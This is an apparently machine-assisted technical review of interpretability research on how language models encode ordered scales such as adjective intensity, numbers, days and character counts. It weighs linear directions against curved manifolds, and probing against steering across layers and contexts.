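A low cosine between probes does not rule out a shared direction. For ten items, Σyᵢ² is 82.5, so if each step along the scale is 5.5 percent of L, R is 0.25 and the cosine is 0.2. The direction from the first scale would still order the second well, with a correlation of about 0.94 between position and rank, because in 1,536 dimensions the individual parts of the second scale's items add random noise of only about 2.6 percent of L along any one direction. The correlation would probably be lower in real activations, which vary in far fewer independent ways.

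A model can use two nearly perpendicular directions for the same scale. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of a pair of two-digit numbers. The model first represents each number's size along a direction at that number's token. An attention head then copies the first number to the second number's token, placing it along a nearly perpendicular direction. Moving the activation within the plane of these two directions changed the model's answer predictably.

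Keeping the two numbers in separate directions lets the model compare them. The copy adds to what is already in the residual stream, so if both numbers used the same direction, the model would have only their sum. The pairs (70, 30) and (30, 70) would both give 100, and the model could not determine which number was larger. In this model, some neurons compare the numbers within limited ranges and later neurons combine the results. Two probes for number, one for each direction, would have a cosine near zero even though they measure the same property.

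### Evidence that scales have something in common

Several findings suggest that scales are not entirely separate. In BERT, the vector for "awesome" minus "good" helps order words on unrelated scales, although word rarity may explain part of this. In Llama 2, Heinzerling and Inui's edits to one numeric property also moved the others in the same direction.

Those side effects can occur even when the directions are nearly perpendicular, because rank correlation measures how consistently an answer changes, not how much. Suppose the directions for elevation and birth year have a cosine of 0.1. Moving an activation by 10 along the first then moves it by 1 along the second. If the stated birth year rises slightly with each such edit, the rank correlation is 1, the same as if the two directions were identical.

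Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found a different kind of sharing in Pythia-1.4B. They split each activation after the model's first feed-forward block into one part for an item's place in a sequence and another for the sequence itself. Combining the place part of the Roman numeral III with the sequence part of "January" gave "March", although they had not used Roman numerals to find the split. A probe they trained to read the last digit of a number also worked on 94 of 102 items from other sequences, such as months, days and letters, where guessing would get about 10 right.

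*Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) reports a similar overlap: a single attention head continues both numerals and number words and, given a month, produces the next rank. So models can share information about place in a sequence between numbers and months. But the probe of Gould and colleagues has ten separate outputs, one for each last digit, and nothing in it ranks 7 above 3. Representing March as third is also different from representing it as "more" than February.

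The evidence for a shared line is mixed even across different ways of writing the same quantity. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), a single linear probe on Mistral-7B predicted the logarithm of numbers in both ordinary and scientific notation with an R² above 0.998. For numbers in scientific papers, a linear probe reached only 0.51. Cacioli found that equal quantities in different units, such as 2 minutes and 120 seconds, had less similar activations than different quantities in the same unit. That comparison uses the whole activation, so differences in wording may have affected the result more than the quantity did. The two phrases could still have the same position along a direction for duration.

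Scales can also have the same shape without sharing a direction. In *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026), the numbers 1 to 9 stayed in order in several tasks, but each task had its own cluster of activations. The clusters matched almost exactly after they were shifted, rotated and rescaled. Since a rotation can turn any direction into any other, this match does not show that the numbers are ordered along the same direction in each cluster.

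Extending the minimum-norm argument suggests when sharing a readout would be worthwhile. Singh assumes a separate readout for each scale and leaves its length out of the penalty. Suppose instead that the penalty includes readout length, and that the network must learn two five-item scales, each with a margin of 1. If the readout has length r, the embeddings of one scale can shrink to a total squared length of 10/r². With separate readouts, the penalty for each scale is r² + 10/r², which is at least 2√10, so the total for both is at least 12.6. With one shared readout, the total penalty is r² + 20/r², which can be as low as 8.9.

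Sharing therefore takes fewer directions, but two scales can share one only if no item needs different scores on them. "Scorching" and "gigantic" could share a direction because each belongs mainly to one scale. A whale, for example, ranks high for size but low for price per kilogram, so a single score can't represent both. On this reasoning, adjective scales should share a direction for intensity more than noun scales such as size, speed and cost share one. Nobody has compared the two kinds of scale in one model.

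### A test for one direction or many

The best test of whether scales share a direction would use one model and one layer, with words from at least a dozen scales in ordinary sentences. The experimenter would find a direction from all the scales except one, then use it to order the words on the scale left out. Comparing it with a direction found from other words on that scale would show how much better a specific direction does. Steering along each direction would then test whether the model uses it.

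The possible results are:

| Measurement | One direction for all scales | One direction per scale | A shared part and a specific part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the left-out scale along the direction from the others | As good as along its own direction | No better than chance | Between the two |
| Steering along the direction from the other scales | As strong as along its own direction | No effect | Weaker effect |
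| Steering along its own direction, with the shared part removed | No effect | Full effect | Weaker effect |

The experimenter should measure how far the output moves as well as whether it moves consistently, because even a tiny shared component can give a high rank correlation. The experiment would also need to control for word frequency, since a direction that represents rarity could order many scales by itself.

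The scales should also include some where a stronger word means less of something, such as "small", "tiny" and "minuscule". If the scales share a general direction for "more", "minuscule" would be at the low end, with "small" above it and "enormous" at the top. If they share a general direction for intensity instead, "minuscule" would be near "enormous", with "small" below both.

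## Scales that form curves instead of lines

A direction can order the words of a scale perfectly even if their activations lie on a curve that bends through other dimensions, as long as the curve keeps moving forward along the direction. Researchers call such a curve a representation manifold, a term they also use for surfaces that represent properties with two or more dimensions. Researchers have found open curves for years, ages, letters and counts, and closed loops for days and months.

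### Five words on a half circle

Suppose a model spaces five words evenly around a half circle with a radius of 1.

| Word | Activation | Position along the first principal component | Gap from the previous word |
|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | (−1, 0) | −1 | |
| bad | (−0.71, 0.71) | −0.71 | 0.29 |
| okay | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| good | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| awesome | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.29 |

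The first principal component, shown on the horizontal axis, accounts for 78 percent of the variance, and the words are in perfect order along it. A linear probe that predicts the ranks 1 to 5 has an R² of 0.977. These results would usually count as good evidence that the words lie along a line.

The gaps along the axis are misleading, though. Neighboring words are equally far apart on the half circle, but "awesome" is so close to "good" along the axis that it looks barely better. This is the opposite of the distortion in Singh's networks, where the end items spread out.

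The straight path from "horrible" to "awesome" also misses the words in between. Its midpoint is (0, 0), which is a distance of 1 from all five words. If the model outputs whichever word has the largest dot product with the activation, the output along this path stays at "horrible" until the midpoint, where all five words tie, and then switches to "awesome". Moving around the half circle instead produces every word in turn.

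The second number falls as intensity rises, from 1 for "okay" to 0.71 for "bad" and "good" and 0 for "horrible" and "awesome". As the first section showed, no linear reading of a polarity axis can recover intensity. The half circle is useful to the model because a linear reading of it can recover both polarity and intensity. The V-shaped arrangement of emotions that Choi and Weber found has the same advantage.

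### Why a model might bend a scale

One reason scales form curves is that a line with many distinguishable levels has to be very long, as Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which makes very long vectors hard to use. The table compares the longest vector a model needs to keep 150 levels at least 1 unit apart under four arrangements, each centered on zero.

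| Arrangement | Dimensions | Length of the longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 74.5 |
| Circle | 2 | 23.9 |
| Slow circle plus fast circle | 4 | 2.7 |
| A separate direction for each level | 150 | 0.7 |

The third arrangement puts level i at

(1.75 cos θ, 1.75 sin θ, 2.01 cos 12θ, 2.01 sin 12θ), with θ = 2πi/150.

The last two numbers go around a circle 12 times while the first two go around another circle once. The fast circle separates neighbors, and the slow circle separates levels that fall at nearly the same point on the fast one. However, levels 12 steps apart are about as close together as neighbors, so a little noise could turn 40 into 52.

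Curving a short scale saves much less space than curving a long one. Five levels need a length of only 2 on a line, compared with 0.85 on a circle. Saving space is therefore a strong explanation for curves in counts up to 150, but a weak one for curves in scales such as warm, hot and scorching.

A second reason is that a curve lets the next layer compute more functions of a value with linear operations. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) note in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* that each layer reads its input largely through such operations. If a model stores a value z only as a position on a line, linear operations can produce only a multiple of z plus a constant. If it stores z, z² and z³ in separate dimensions, the points trace a curve as z varies, and linear operations can produce any cubic function of z.

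The training text may also produce curves by itself. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) that how often two months or two years occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that word vectors learned from such co-occurrences vary as waves along their principal components. For months, the waves come in pairs that form circles. For a scale with two ends, the first component runs from one end to the other, the second separates the middle from the ends, and later ones rise and fall more times along the scale.

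Under these assumptions, if the association between items falls off slowly over the length of the scale, the variances of the components are in the ratio 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The first component then accounts for only about 61 percent of the variance, even though every item is in order along it. A first component with a modest share of the variance is therefore not evidence against an ordered scale.

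The proof covers simple word vectors, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in the activations of large language models. The word vectors for the months still formed a circle even after Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the season, so they still carry information about the order of the months.

### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

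Some text, such as old emails, has a fixed line width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains, but its input tokens don't come with their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose re-wrapped to widths between 15 and 150 characters.

A linear probe predicted the character count from early activations with an R² of 0.985, but even a score this high can't rule out a curve. A linear probe would also score 0.985 on 150 points spaced evenly around a half circle. The exact match is a coincidence, since the model's curve has a different shape.

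Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95 percent of their variance. As the difference between two counts grew, the cosine between their averages fell below zero and then rose again, as we would expect from a long curve folded into a few dimensions.

They also used a sparse dictionary, a method that learns a large set of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a combination of just a few. Ten features together trace the curve, each responding to a limited range of character counts. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts. For most counts, two features were active, and their relative strengths indicated where the count fell between them.

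To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a line that had reached 42 characters and was about to continue with "aluminum". They subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for another. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This shows that the model uses the subspace, but a single direction inside it could have produced the effect.

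Their study of attention heads is better evidence that the bending matters. One head compares the current count with the line width. Before the comparison, the vectors for count and width have a cosine of at most about 0.25. The head's weights rotate them so that the cosine is close to 1 when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the line is nearly full. Positions on two straight lines could not produce a peak near the width, because their product keeps growing as the count rises.

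Shorter scales in the same model curve less. To predict whether the next word fits on the line, the model compares the word's length with the number of characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues examined both quantities for values from 1 to 15 and found only moderate curvature, which they attribute to the smaller range. The two scales are nearly perpendicular, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

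### Years, letters and ages

Modell and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the information about years in GPT-2 small's activations for 1900 to 1999. The years formed a curve. The researchers measured each year's distance from 1900 along this curve by stepping between nearby points. These distances put the years in almost perfect order, with a Spearman's rho above 0.99 and a Kendall's tau of 0.97.

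Recent years were further apart on the curve than earlier ones. Distances along the curve matched differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99. By this formula, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Modell and colleagues chose 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year. They tried the formula only after finding that distances did not match differences in calendar years, so it describes the spacing after the fact.

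Their theory explains how a curve could preserve spacing when no direction does. If the cosine between nearby points depends only on the difference between their values, then lengths along the curve are proportional to differences in value, however much the curve bends. On the half circle, the four arcs between neighboring words are equal, even though the words are unevenly spaced along the axis.

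Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared distances in activations with distances in a model's output. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" and averaged the activations for questions with the same answer. Ages and letters lay on open curves, while days and months lay on loops. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, and correlated distances along it with distances between activations:

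| Property | Activation distance along the curve | Activation distance in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |

Steering along the activation curve moved the model's answer through neighboring values in order. When the steering followed a straight line, the answer jumped between distant values, as on the half circle, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any value on the scale. But these activations came from a layer close to the output, where the answer is largely determined, so the curve may reflect similarities between possible answers more than how the model stores age.

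### Days and months as loops

Engels and colleagues found the circles in the first section by grouping features that pointed in similar directions. They call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates depend on each other. A half circle is also irreducible, even though its points can be in order along a single direction. No single direction puts the points of a full circle in order, as the twelve months in the first section showed.

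A model can represent days and months as circles and still be bad at calculating with them. GPT-2's activations contain both circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months. Mistral 7B got 31 of the day questions and 125 of the month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. In these two models, Engels and colleagues replaced one day's or month's point on the circle with another's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

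They also found that Mistral placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, and inferred that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer. The output barely changed near each day but changed rapidly between days. Steering at a late layer, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, gave a smoother response.

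Gupta and colleagues reproduced the time-of-day shifts, which were at most about 6 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the plane of the circle, based on the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents time of day almost entirely in directions outside that plane.

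Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations moved towards the center of the circle but stayed near one day's radius. Gupta and colleagues also examined 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a day. After they subtracted the part of each activation that depended only on the preceding text, the excerpts formed seven clusters.

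The circle therefore has the days in the right order, but the researchers interpolated much of the curve between them. Words such as "warm" and "hot" are also separate items, so a point halfway between them might not represent an intermediate heat. Days may be an unusually discrete case, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous properties such as color for future work.

### Four ordinal tasks in three models

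Bassi and Tomar asked whether Gurnee and colleagues' findings extend to other ordered quantities and models. They studied Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks, one of which has two parts:

- Bracket depth is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10.
- Indentation is how far a line of Python code is indented, from 0 to 5 levels.
- Table position is the row (0 to 14) and column (0 to 8) of an entry.
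- Numeric magnitude is a number's size to the nearest lower power of ten, from 0 for 1–9 to 8 for hundreds of millions.

They averaged the activations of each value's tokens and applied PCA to the averages. In the Gemma models, they also counted how many of the 20 features that varied most between values were monotonic along the scale. Probe scores in the table are accuracies, except those for numeric magnitude, which are R².

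| Quantity | Components for 90% of the variance | Best probe score | Monotonic features, 2B and 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 0.53–0.57 | 4 and 5 |
| Table column | 1 | 0.98–1.00 | not reported |
| Table row | 1–4 | 0.75–0.82 | 2 and 1 |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 0.94–0.95 | 4 and 4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 4–5 | 0.54–0.69 | 0 and 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth and table column form one-dimensional manifolds, because the first component accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance in the middle and later layers. For bracket depth, this is probably weak evidence that the activations are ordered by depth. In Gemma-2-2B, the average activation for depth 0 points in a different direction from the rest, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical.

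One outlier can produce such a high share. Suppose depth 0 is 10 units from the center of a cluster of the other ten depths, each of which is 1 unit from that center in an unrelated direction. The first component then accounts for about 91 percent of the variance but only separates depth 0 from the rest. Even if the other ten were in random order along it, about 59 percent of all pairs would be in the right order.

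Depths 2 to 10 could still be ordered despite their similarity, since a large shared part could hide small graded differences. One bracket feature did rise steadily with depth. Repeating the PCA without depth 0 would be a simple way to check for these differences. The probe results also call for caution, because the probe was at least 99 percent accurate on its training data but only 53 to 57 percent accurate on new data.

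The figures for Qwen are also hard to interpret. Bassi and Tomar report a first-component share of 47 to 54 percent for indentation, but in Qwen's middle layers it jumps to nearly 100 percent. For numeric magnitude they report 40 to 62 percent, but the share in Qwen reaches 95 percent at one layer. The massive activations that Delisle and Tan found in another Qwen model could cause such jumps, especially if they occurred mostly on tokens with one value, such as 0.

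Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity forms a clean line when the model can compute it from the token alone, and give bracket depth and table column as examples. Bracket depth, their main example, does not fit this explanation, because an opening bracket looks the same at depth 1 and depth 5, so the model has to use the preceding brackets.

For numeric magnitude, 10 to 12 of the top 20 features responded mainly to particular values, but their responses were erratic and none was monotonic at any layer tested. A monotonic direction could still exist. For example, if three features respond to small, medium and large numbers respectively, adding them with weights of 1, 2 and 3 gives a position that rises with size. Claude also has features that respond to limited ranges of character counts, and a linear probe predicted those counts very accurately, but the probe for numeric magnitude was much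 less accurate.

Finally, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's positions along the three main components with those of a token that had a different value. They compared the drop in the probe's score with the drop from patching three random directions.

| Quantity | Drop from main components | Drop from random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.26–0.42 | at most 0.002 |
| Table column | 0.65–0.83 | at most 0.007 |
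| Table row | 0.58–0.69 | at most 0.010 |
| Indentation | 0.49–0.67 | at most 0.001 |
| Numeric magnitude (R²) | 8.2–22.2 | 0.001–3.1 |

The contrast is large, but much of it follows from the experiment's design. The main components are the directions in which the averages differ most, and random directions are a weak comparison for any patch, as the section on methods explains. For numeric magnitude, the probe on Gemma-2-9B was worse than guessing the average even before patching, with an R² of −2.92. Bassi and Tomar report a ratio above 28 for every combination, but in Qwen the drop from patching the main components was only about seven times the drop from patching random directions.

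The experiment measured only what a probe could decode, not how the models' output changed. In the abstract they presented at a 2026 conference, Bassi and Tomar say patching "causally confirms" that the subspaces carry information about the task. In the full paper, they say they did not test whether the models' behavior depends on those subspaces.

### How models represent the size of numbers

Other studies found a clearer order for numbers. Cacioli compared the activations for pairs of numbers. Differences in log magnitude explained 55 to 63 percent of the variance in the activations' dissimilarity, and differences in the number of digits explained 8 to 15 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) used PCA and partial least squares to project activations onto a single number line and also found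 compressed spacing.

A curved scale projected onto one axis can look like a straight scale compressed towards one end. If five items are evenly spaced on a quarter circle, their positions along one axis are 0, 0.38, 0.71, 0.92 and 1, so the gaps shrink towards the top. Comparing distances in the full activation space with distances along the axis would help to distinguish the two cases.

The type of text probably explains some of the disagreement with Bassi and Tomar, who took their numbers from web pages. The near-perfect probe described in the previous section worked on very specific prompts, and *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* attributes its success to overfitting to their format. The probe did much worse on scientific papers, where numbers play many different roles. A year, a price and a page number may all be close to 2,000, but they have little else in common that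 would lead a model to treat them alike.

A model may also store more about a number than its size. Cacioli cites Levy and Geva, who found that models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. On such a circle, 9 is next to 0, which is useful for addition but does not put 19 and 90 in order of size.

### What is left of the single direction

If a scale forms an open curve, a single direction may still separate its items and put them in order, but it no longer gives their spacing or captures everything the model stores about the scale. If the scale forms a closed loop, a single direction cannot put the items in order either. A curve is also one possible reason Heinzerling and Inui needed several components for birth years.

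Even when a scale forms a curve, later layers might use only one direction. In the half-circle example, patching the horizontal position of "okay" into "awesome" gives (0, 0), while replacing the whole activation gives (0, 1). If both changes make the model respond as it does to "okay", the model is using the horizontal position, and straight-line steering along that axis should work. If only the second change does, the model depends on the curve.

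This comparison would be worth running on adjectives, because the best evidence for curves so far comes from numbers, counts and the calendar. A scale of five adjectives would save little space by curving, but it might still curve in a way that makes intensity readable alongside polarity. An experimenter could run the test at several layers, first with "okay", "good" and "awesome", and then with "okay", "bad" and "horrible".

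## Whether the order holds across layers and contexts

A transformer changes a word's activation at every layer, and the same word can appear in different sentences. An order that an experimenter finds at one layer, in one set of sentences, may not hold at other layers or in other sentences.

Three claims about layers are easy to confuse. The weakest is that each layer has some direction that puts the items in order. A stronger claim is that the same direction does so at every layer. A separate claim is that changing an item's position at a given layer changes the output.

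### Layer profiles that seem to disagree

Four studies of graded concepts report where in the network their results were best:

| Study | What it measured | Best depth |
|---|---|---|
| Garí Soler and Apidianaki | Order of adjectives in BERT | Better after layer 3, best in the last four of 12 layers |
| Singh | Order of sizes, digits and months in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Roughly the same at all depths |
| Tigges and colleagues | Effect of patching sentiment in a new kind of text | Near the middle |
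| Heinzerling and Inui | Order of stated birth years after edits in Llama 2 7B | 20 to 40 percent of the way through |

The first two studies read positions and the other two changed them, so the profiles don't have to agree.

The late peak in BERT comes from one intensity vector, "awesome" minus "good", which the experimenters recomputed at each layer. Other vectors peak elsewhere in BERT. With vectors built from whole datasets, the best layer was 8 for DeMelo, 12 for Crowd and 6 for Wilkinson. In their later multilingual study, Garí Soler and Apidianaki found that the vector from this one pair ordered the DeMelo words best at layer 9 in English and Spanish, layer 3 in French and layer 2 in Greek. On the English Wilkinson scales, it did best at layer 1. Each pair of words accounts for 1.6 percentage points on Wilkinson, so one or two more correctly ordered pairs can make a layer the best.

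The order in Qwen may change little with depth because Singh gave the model each word without a sentence. The vectors that the model looks up for "tiny" and "enormous" may already be in order, and later layers have little to add without context. This is likelier than Singh's suggestion that Qwen had finished learning the order before the measurement, since BERT had finished learning too. Singh also took the best of three principal components at each layer, which would hide a move from one component to another. The probe for digits did change with depth, performing worst in the middle layers, which Singh attributes to the outlying "0".

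A birth year is different because it is not part of the name's tokens. The model has to combine "Karl" with "Popper" and retrieve his birth year, which takes some layers. The answer then appears at a later token, so an edit to the name has to come before the model copies the year there. This would explain why edits worked best fairly early, but not at the very start. But the evidence for the 30 percent figure is thin. Heinzerling and Inui call their search "cursory", and it covered only one property in one model. They then used the same depth for every other property and model.

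Tigges and colleagues argue that if the sentiment direction only reflected the words' own vectors, patching would work best at the first or last layer. They speculate that the model forms more abstract concepts in its middle layers.

Probes for polarity and emotion show no common pattern across layers either. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), accuracy for concepts including sentiment and truthfulness varied little from three-eighths of the way through the network onwards. Many of the scores were above 0.96 out of 1, which leaves little room for differences between layers. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), scores for ten categories of emotion rose to a peak at layer 11 and then fell, but were similar from layer 8 to layer 17. The best probe identified 63.6 percent of emotions in new texts, compared with 54.6 percent for a classifier that used only the words.

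Two models can develop similar valence axes at very different depths. Van der Ben and colleagues found that valence appeared in the early layers of Gemma-4-E4B but built up gradually through the late layers of Apertus-8B.

### Whether one direction serves every layer

Most of these studies fitted a new direction at each layer, so a steady score does not mean the direction stayed the same. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared directions for 17 types of concept in 29 models. For each concept, it measured the cosine between the directions at the first and last layers of the range in which the model assembles the concept. The cosine averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of cases.

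*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes a similar rotation in steering directions for risk-taking. One exception was a direction obtained by giving the model a persona, which kept a cosine of about 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across a gap of 14 to 16 layers. The directions from different methods rotated together, so their relations to one another were similar at each depth. Averaging each direction over layers before comparing them would hide those relations.

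A direction from an early layer can still order words correctly in a later layer, even when its cosine with the later layer's direction is low. Suppose an early layer stores heat as (h, 0), and a later layer adds a second copy, twice as large, in another dimension. The activation becomes (h, 2h), which changes with heat along the direction (0.45, 0.89). The cosine between this direction and the original is 0.45, yet the first coordinate still puts warm, hot and scorching in perfect order. By the same arithmetic, a cosine of 0.285 could mean that the model has kept the original part intact and added a perpendicular part about 3.4 times as large. It could also mean that the model has shrunk the original part so much that other differences between the words obscure the order.

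Some experiments have applied a direction from one layer at other layers. Tigges and colleagues used a sentiment direction from the first layer of GPT-2 small to measure the sentiment of words at later layers, and the results were still sensible at layer 10. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a feature from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and added it to earlier layers. The effect was about as strong as at layer 28, probably because the residual stream carried the added vector forward. Similar features were common in adjacent layers, and the similarity decreased with distance.

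Neither experiment tested an ordered scale. Doing so would require building an intensity direction at one layer and using it to rank held-out adjectives at the others. Repeating this for every layer of BERT would give a 12-by-12 table of rank correlations. High correlations throughout would mean that one direction works at every layer, while high correlations only near the diagonal would mean that each layer needs its own. No such table for a graded concept appears to have been published.

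### Where pushing changes the output

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, measured the effect of a small push along a direction at every layer of GPT-2 models, re-estimating the direction at each layer. They used ten tasks with two possible answers each, and four of the tasks were about the sentiment of reviews. The layers where the push had the most effect depended on the task. For some tasks the effect grew almost steadily towards the last layer, while for others it was about equally large over a broad band of middle and late layers.

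The measured output was a score along the concept's direction at the end of the network, not generated text. A push at the last layer changes this score directly, so late layers may look more effective by this measure than they would if judged by generated text.

Small pushes at several layers also require less total intervention than one large push. Nettasinghe and Joseph measure total intervention as Σuₖ², where uₖ is the size of the push at layer k. If each push changes the output by gₖuₖ, the total change is Σgₖuₖ. Suppose ten layers all have g = 1 and the target change is 1. A single layer needs a push of 1, which gives Σuₖ² = 1, while ten layers need a push of 0.1 each, which gives Σuₖ² = 0.1. In GPT-2-large, Σuₖ² was often at least ten times as large when pushing only at the last layer as it was under the best schedule.

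Later layers can also undo the effect of steering. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered happiness at one layer, chosen because probes worked well there. The change showed up at that layer but disappeared a few layers later, and the model's behavior did not change. In the same paper, steering over a range of layers, as Heinzerling and Inui did, had an effect that lasted to the output.

### The best layer to read is not always the best to steer

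Experimenters often steer at the layer where a probe is most accurate. Wang, Dang and colleagues (September 2026) tested this practice in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, using three models that take text, audio and images. They measured the effect of steering on five emotions by using a separate classifier to score the emotion in the generated text.

| Model | Layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation between the two across layers |
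|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

(Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 27 is the last layer of Qwen.)

In Qwen, steering towards joy at layer 27 raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, no more than a random direction did. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Wang and colleagues call this a 26-fold gap, but the two interventions differ in both the depth and the number of layers steered. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. That ratio is also very uncertain, because the confidence intervals for both single-layer effects include zero.

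The seven-layer distance between Qwen's two peaks also exaggerates how far apart reading and steering are. The probe had already reached 95 percent of its highest accuracy by layer 20, where steering worked best. Its accuracy barely changes after that, so the exact layer of its peak matters little. Wang and colleagues also trained the Qwen probes on audio or images and tested them on text, which requires a representation that all three share. A probe trained and tested on text might peak at a different layer.

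The result does support the view that a probe's accuracy at the last layer is a poor reason to steer there. Wang and colleagues projected Qwen's activations at each layer onto its vocabulary and found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. By layer 27, the last layer, the next word is largely determined, and no later layers remain to process a change to the activations.

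They also propose that steering works best between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way through every model. Three layers chosen at random would fall within a range that narrow about 17 percent of the time. It is also doubtful that MiniCPM belongs in the group, since steering it towards joy at four layers had no detectable effect.

A layer's probe accuracy sometimes predicts how well steering works there. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested steering as a way to reduce transcription errors in speech models. For speakers' gender in Whisper, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.004. For speakers' age in HuBERT it was 0.64, and the best layer for probing was next to the best layer for steering. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect of steering at several layers, and for a graded concept should also check the order of the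 outputs at each one. Wang and colleagues did not test whether steering at a given layer puts mild and strong emotions in the right order.

### Tall for a jockey, tall for a building

The meaning of a graded adjective depends on a comparison class, the set of things that the speaker has in mind. In an example from *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019), Phobos is a big moon of Mars but a small celestial body. The paper describes models trained on artificial scenes in which a shape counted as big or small relative to the other shapes. The models failed to learn a general meaning of "big" that they could combine with other words, although four-year-olds can adjust "tall" to the objects in front of them.

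*How Large Are Lions?* (2019) dealt with comparison classes by ranking adjectives noun by noun. To rank "cold" against "frigid", it took every noun that both words describe, compared the temperatures given in text for that noun with each adjective, and then took a majority vote across the nouns. The method uses measurements from text, not model activations.

A direction could track either an absolute property or the property relative to a class. The phrases "a tall jockey" and "a short building" would distinguish the two, because a direction for absolute height should place the building higher, while a direction for "tall for its kind" should place the jockey higher. The experiments on size in earlier sections can't show which one a direction tracks, because they used nouns or adjectives alone, or placed competing adjectives in the same sentences. No published study appears to have run this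 test on a language model's activations.

A word's sense also changes with context. "Hot" lies between "warm" and "scalding" for a drink, but between "pretty" and "sexy" for a person. A temperature direction should place "warm" in "warm soup" above "cool" in "cool soup", but it should not place "warm" in "warm smile" above "cool" in "cool reply", because neither word describes temperature there.

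### BERT in selected and random sentences

Garí Soler and Apidianaki selected sentences that suited every word of a half-scale and expected them to give better rankings than random sentences. The table shows pairwise accuracy at the best layer.

| Vector built from | Tested on | Selected sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | DeMelo | 0.646 | 0.626 |
| Wilkinson | DeMelo | 0.584 | 0.557 |
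| DeMelo | Crowd | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Wilkinson | Crowd | 0.706 | 0.703 |
| DeMelo | Wilkinson | 0.918 | 0.918 |
| Crowd | Wilkinson | 0.869 | 0.836 |

Selecting sentences never lowered the score in these six comparisons, but the largest gain was 3.3 points. With "awesome" minus "good", random sentences scored slightly higher on DeMelo, at 0.659 against 0.653 for selected ones.

A favorable interpretation is that BERT has learned a stable intensity for each word across sentences, but the ranking may instead be insensitive to context, placing "warm" at the same point whether it describes weather or a smile. Garí Soler and Apidianaki also point out that most random sentences probably use a word in its most common sense. Random sentences are therefore suitable if the scale is about that sense.

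The design makes it hard to choose between these readings. Suppose a word's position along the direction in a given sentence is the sum of three parts: one for the word, one for the sentence, and one for their interaction. The experimenters put every word of a half-scale into the same ten sentences, so the sentence's part is the same for each word and cancels when we compare their positions, though only approximately with the cosines they used. A context could therefore move the whole scale a long way without changing the ranking. Averaging over the ten sentences also shrinks the interaction to about a third of its size, if it varies independently between sentences.

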